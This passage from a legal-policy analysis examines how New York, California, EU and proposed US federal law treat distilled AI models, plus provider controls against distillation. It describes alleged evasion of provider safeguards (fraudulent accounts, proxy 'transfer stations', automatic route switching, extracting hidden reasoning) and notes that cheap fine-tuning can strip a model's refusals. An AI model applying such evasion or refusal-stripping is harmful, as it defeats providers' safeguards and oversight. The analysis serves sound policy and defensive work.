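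Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed the distillation clause. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes fine-tuning, but the text mentions neither the teacher's training nor the compute that generated the student's data. A distilled model therefore qualifies as a frontier model only if its own training exceeded the threshold, and one of the main reasons to distil is to avoid training on that scale.

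The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of frontier models will have to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of each new model. This may help a later developer learn a teacher model's terms, though the Act doesn't require that developer to follow them. New York has opened registration for the largest developers, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

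### California's compulsory licence term

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to make their licensees keep marking content as AI-generated. It originally gave providers 96 hours to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had disabled this marking. The licensee then had to stop using the system, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* as it stood before a rewrite in September 2026. The statute itself imposed this duty on the licensee, so it didn't depend on the wording of the contract.

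Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the rewrite, SB 1000, became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill cuts the revocation deadline from 96 hours to 48 and adds a contract term requiring the licensee to ensure that the system includes data about the content's origin, where technically feasible.

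These rules don't cover a student model trained only on outputs. Its developer may have a contract with the provider, but the marking duty applies to the system the provider licensed. The student is a different system, and training it doesn't disable anything. A developer who licenses a provider's weights and fine-tunes them has a weaker argument that the rules don't apply, because the result could well be the licensed system in modified form.

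Text-only student models may fall outside the Act. A 2025 summary by the California Legislature describes the hidden markings as required for images, video and audio, so under the version it summarizes, a provider did not have to mark the 50,000 text answers in the running example.

SB 1000 affects distilled models more through the duties it places on their own developers. The Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but Morrison Foerster explains that it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. So the developer of a distilled image generator may have to mark its images herself, just as she might if she had trained it on her own photographs.

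### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Duties under the EU's AI Act likewise depend on the model itself, regardless of its teacher's terms. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

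A provider that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The open-source exemption then no longer applies, and the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

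The Act's recital 111 includes "synthetic data generation" in the training compute. The Commission's guidelines accordingly count the compute that a teacher uses to write a student's training data, though they leave out synthetic data that is already publicly accessible. This rarely makes much difference. Take 400 billion tokens, Nathan Lambert's upper estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together collected from Claude. Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure) and performs two operations per parameter. Writing the data then takes

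2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

which is less than 1 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. Training the teacher took far more, but nobody did that to improve the student, so it probably doesn't count.

A compute threshold therefore misses most of what a student gains from its teacher. The Commission can make up for this by designating a model below 10<sup>25</sup> as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. New York's amended Act contains no comparable power. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Cooley notes that New York's new definition follows California's.

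Many distillers start from somebody else's open weights, and the EU guidelines have a separate rule for them. A developer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if she uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Suppose she further trains a model with 8 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, on 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and hers takes 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is one hundred-thousandth of the amount that would make her a provider. She would have none of the duties above, even if her training had removed the model's refusals.

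For larger students, the training summary could help a teacher's provider a good deal. The Commission's template has a section on synthetic data that a developer created or commissioned, including through distillation. There, the developer has to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data. If Moonshot had used Claude's answers to train Kimi K3, an accurate EU summary would have to name Claude. Moonshot wouldn't have to state whether Anthropic had agreed, but Anthropic could use the admission as proof of lineage. A distiller worried about this might leave the teacher out and risk a fine, or avoid the EU market.

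### H.R. 8283 and the conduct of the distiller

The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 8283, would punish foreign distillers for how they obtained a model's answers. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the "unauthorized extracting" of what a closed model can do, in order to build another model or make one better. The querying must also meet one of three tests:

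- it circumvents access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms that "specifically prohibit the use of model outputs" to train or improve another model.

Meeting one test is enough, so a developer who pays for an account in her own name could commit an attack just by breaking the provider's ban on training. The government could infer her purpose from the volume, pattern or timing of her queries. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider has authorised, is never an attack.

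The bill protects only American-owned closed models, and only against foreign distillers. Its "entities of concern" include companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, and any other foreign person who conducts an attack. A French start-up that trained a rival chatbot on Claude's answers would therefore qualify, but an American start-up that did the same would not.

Under the bill, the State Department would lead a 180-day assessment of who has carried out attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add attackers identified after the first assessment to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to listed organisations. The President could also block all property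 and transactions under American jurisdiction that involve the attackers or account sellers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April 2026. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, submitted nearly the same text as an amendment to a larger bill. The House Rules Committee's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the definition of an attack but moves the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department. Submitting an amendment to that committee only requests a House floor vote, and the published text records no vote.

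Just Security had thought Congress might add the bill to the annual defence authorisation. In October the House and Senate still had separate versions of that legislation, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the Act. This suggests that neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by then.

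### Private terms in a federal definition

Maldonado supports the bill but thinks federal sanctions shouldn't depend on a company's terms of service. Terms are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and forbid many things that pose little security risk. Google's general terms, for example, bar people from using its AI-generated content to develop any machine-learning model. A hobbyist in Brazil who trained a spam filter on Gemini's answers would break those terms and, on a literal reading of the bill, carry out a model extraction attack. If Google deleted that restriction, the same conduct would no longer count as an attack, even though Congress hadn't changed the law.

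The third test would also make liability depend on a user's purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for the computer misuse law in *Van Buren*. Congress could still adopt it in a new statute, but the same worry about ordinary users would apply.

Supporters can reply that a breach of terms wouldn't automatically lead to a penalty. Just Security stresses that the President "may" impose sanctions and can hold them back as a bargaining tool. A President is also unlikely to use them on the Brazilian hobbyist. Supporters can add that many laws depend on private permission. For example, whether someone who enters a warehouse is trespassing depends on what its owner allows.

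This answers the objection to sanctions better than the objection to the public list. The bill requires the government to maintain the list (it "shall" do so), so officials would have less room to leave off a minor offender identified in the assessment. Just Security defends the list as a way for Congress and the public to check findings that otherwise rest on undisclosed records. But the bill doesn't require the government to publish the evidence against each company, and Maldonado wants the government to publish at least a summary.

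Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This looks like the better definition because it would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and would spare people who used their real names. A well-funded foreign company could distil openly under its own name, but the provider could close its account or sue it for breach of contract. She also asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

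### Measures that need no new offence

The White House memo on distillation, NSTM-4, is a statement of policy and creates no offence. Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed it on 23 April. The memo commits the administration to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. Just Security reports that the State Department told diplomats the next day to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

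A bipartisan bill reported on 22 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance might help providers detect distillers, but it would not create any duty that applies to a student model.

The Commerce Department could put distillers on the Entity List under its existing powers. Hansen was still calling for this in mid-November, so the department had probably not listed the accused companies for distillation by then. It had already listed one of them, Z.AI (then called Zhipu), in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but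 this case suggests that it doesn't stop the company from reaching American models through intermediaries.

### The three cases under these laws

Suppose that the teacher in the running example is a closed American model whose terms ban training on its outputs.

| Law | Case 1: the customer trains a student | Case 2: a downloader trains it on her posted answers | Case 3: a second developer trains on the student's answers |
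|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | Only if training the new model takes over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| California's licence term | No, because the student isn't the licensed system | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the student is a general-purpose model on the EU market and she counts as its provider | Same | Same |
| H.R. 8283, if enacted | Yes, if she is foreign | Probably not | Only if the first student is also a closed American model and the developer meets one of the three tests |

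H.R. 8283 has much the same limit as a contract. Its definition covers "querying", and the downloader in case 2 has not queried the teacher. A foreign customer who posted the teacher's answers so that others could train on them might count as an attacker under the bill, but those who trained on them would not.

Sanctions could still affect them indirectly. If the President blocked the property of the company behind a student, American firms would have to stop dealing with that company. Just Security acknowledges that this would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and such a firm could argue that this covers weights it had already downloaded for free. Either way, the sanctions would restrict dealings with the company and wouldn't stop anyone from using the student for fraud.

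The EU's training summaries work better along a chain of models. In case 3, the second developer would have to name the first student, whose own summary should name the original teacher. But if the first student is too small to be a general-purpose model, it doesn't need a summary, so readers couldn't use the summaries to trace the second model back to the teacher. In case 2, the downloader neither created nor commissioned the answers, so she would report them as a public dataset, and her summary might not mention the teacher.

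### Controls before the answers leave

Providers can also try to keep distillers from collecting useful answers. They check customers' identities, limit how many prompts an account can send and block access from some countries. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

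These limits work only until the distiller has collected her answers, and work best against big campaigns. A customer who collects 50,000 answers over 30 days sends about 1,700 prompts a day, which is not unusual for a business. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies also spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

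Providers could spot such patterns more easily by comparing records, but Just Security reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity.

Strict limits also hinder research. A safety researcher who opens a new account and sends thousands of similar prompts, some asking for dangerous information, looks a lot like someone distilling the model. Providers could approve known researchers in advance, but this would favour people at established institutions and let a company choose who examines its products.

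A second method is to hide the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. This removes some of the most useful training material, though a distiller can still train on the answers. The agencies say that Chinese companies found ways to extract the reasoning anyway. Hiding the reasoning has no effect on a student that is already trained, and it prevents outside researchers from checking whether a model's reasoning supports its conclusions or reveals an intention to cheat.

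The agencies' most aggressive recommendation is that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Distillers may notice, since the agencies say the accused companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. But any alterations that go undetected stay in the data. They would affect the downloader in case 2 as much as the customer in case 1, and the student model would keep any flaws it had learned even after its weights became public. Limiting access and hiding reasoning have no such lasting effect.

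Altered answers are also the most harmful of these controls when the provider suspects the wrong person. A researcher who is blocked knows it, but one who receives slightly wrong answers may unknowingly publish false results about the model. People who use a student model trained on those answers could also be misled, even if they never dealt with the provider. Shorter, less detailed answers would be safer than wrong ones but would probably spoil the training data less.

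### Controls after the weights are public

Once a developer has published a student model's weights, the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them hold most of the remaining controls. California will soon impose a legal duty on any site or application that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights, even for free. According to Mayer Brown's (2025) description of the rule before SB 1000, from 1 January 2027 such a site must not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures in its content.

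This rule covers students in all three cases, because the host doesn't need any information about their teachers. But it doesn't cover dangerous answers or violations of training bans, and a host that doesn't know about the missing disclosures isn't in breach. A provider could also ask a host to remove a student voluntarily. Neither kind of removal deletes copies people have already downloaded. Meta gave up trying to suppress unofficial copies of Llama in 2023 as they spread.

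Cloud companies have more influence over very large students, which few people can run on their own machines. They could refuse to run a model whose developer is under sanctions, or one they believe came from a fraudulent campaign. Just Security expects even an Entity List decision to oblige American cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms to screen their dealings with the listed company and its affiliates. These controls would hardly affect small students that run on a laptop, and users with their own servers or a cloud provider in another country could carry on as before.

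Removing a student model from hosts and clouds can also make it harder to find out how dangerous it is. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models by downloading their weights, and university researchers have used the small R1 models to study how distillation changes refusals. After a removal, a university's lawyers may not let its researchers look for a copy elsewhere, as a determined criminal still could. A host could reduce this problem by keeping the weights available to approved researchers after removing them from public download.
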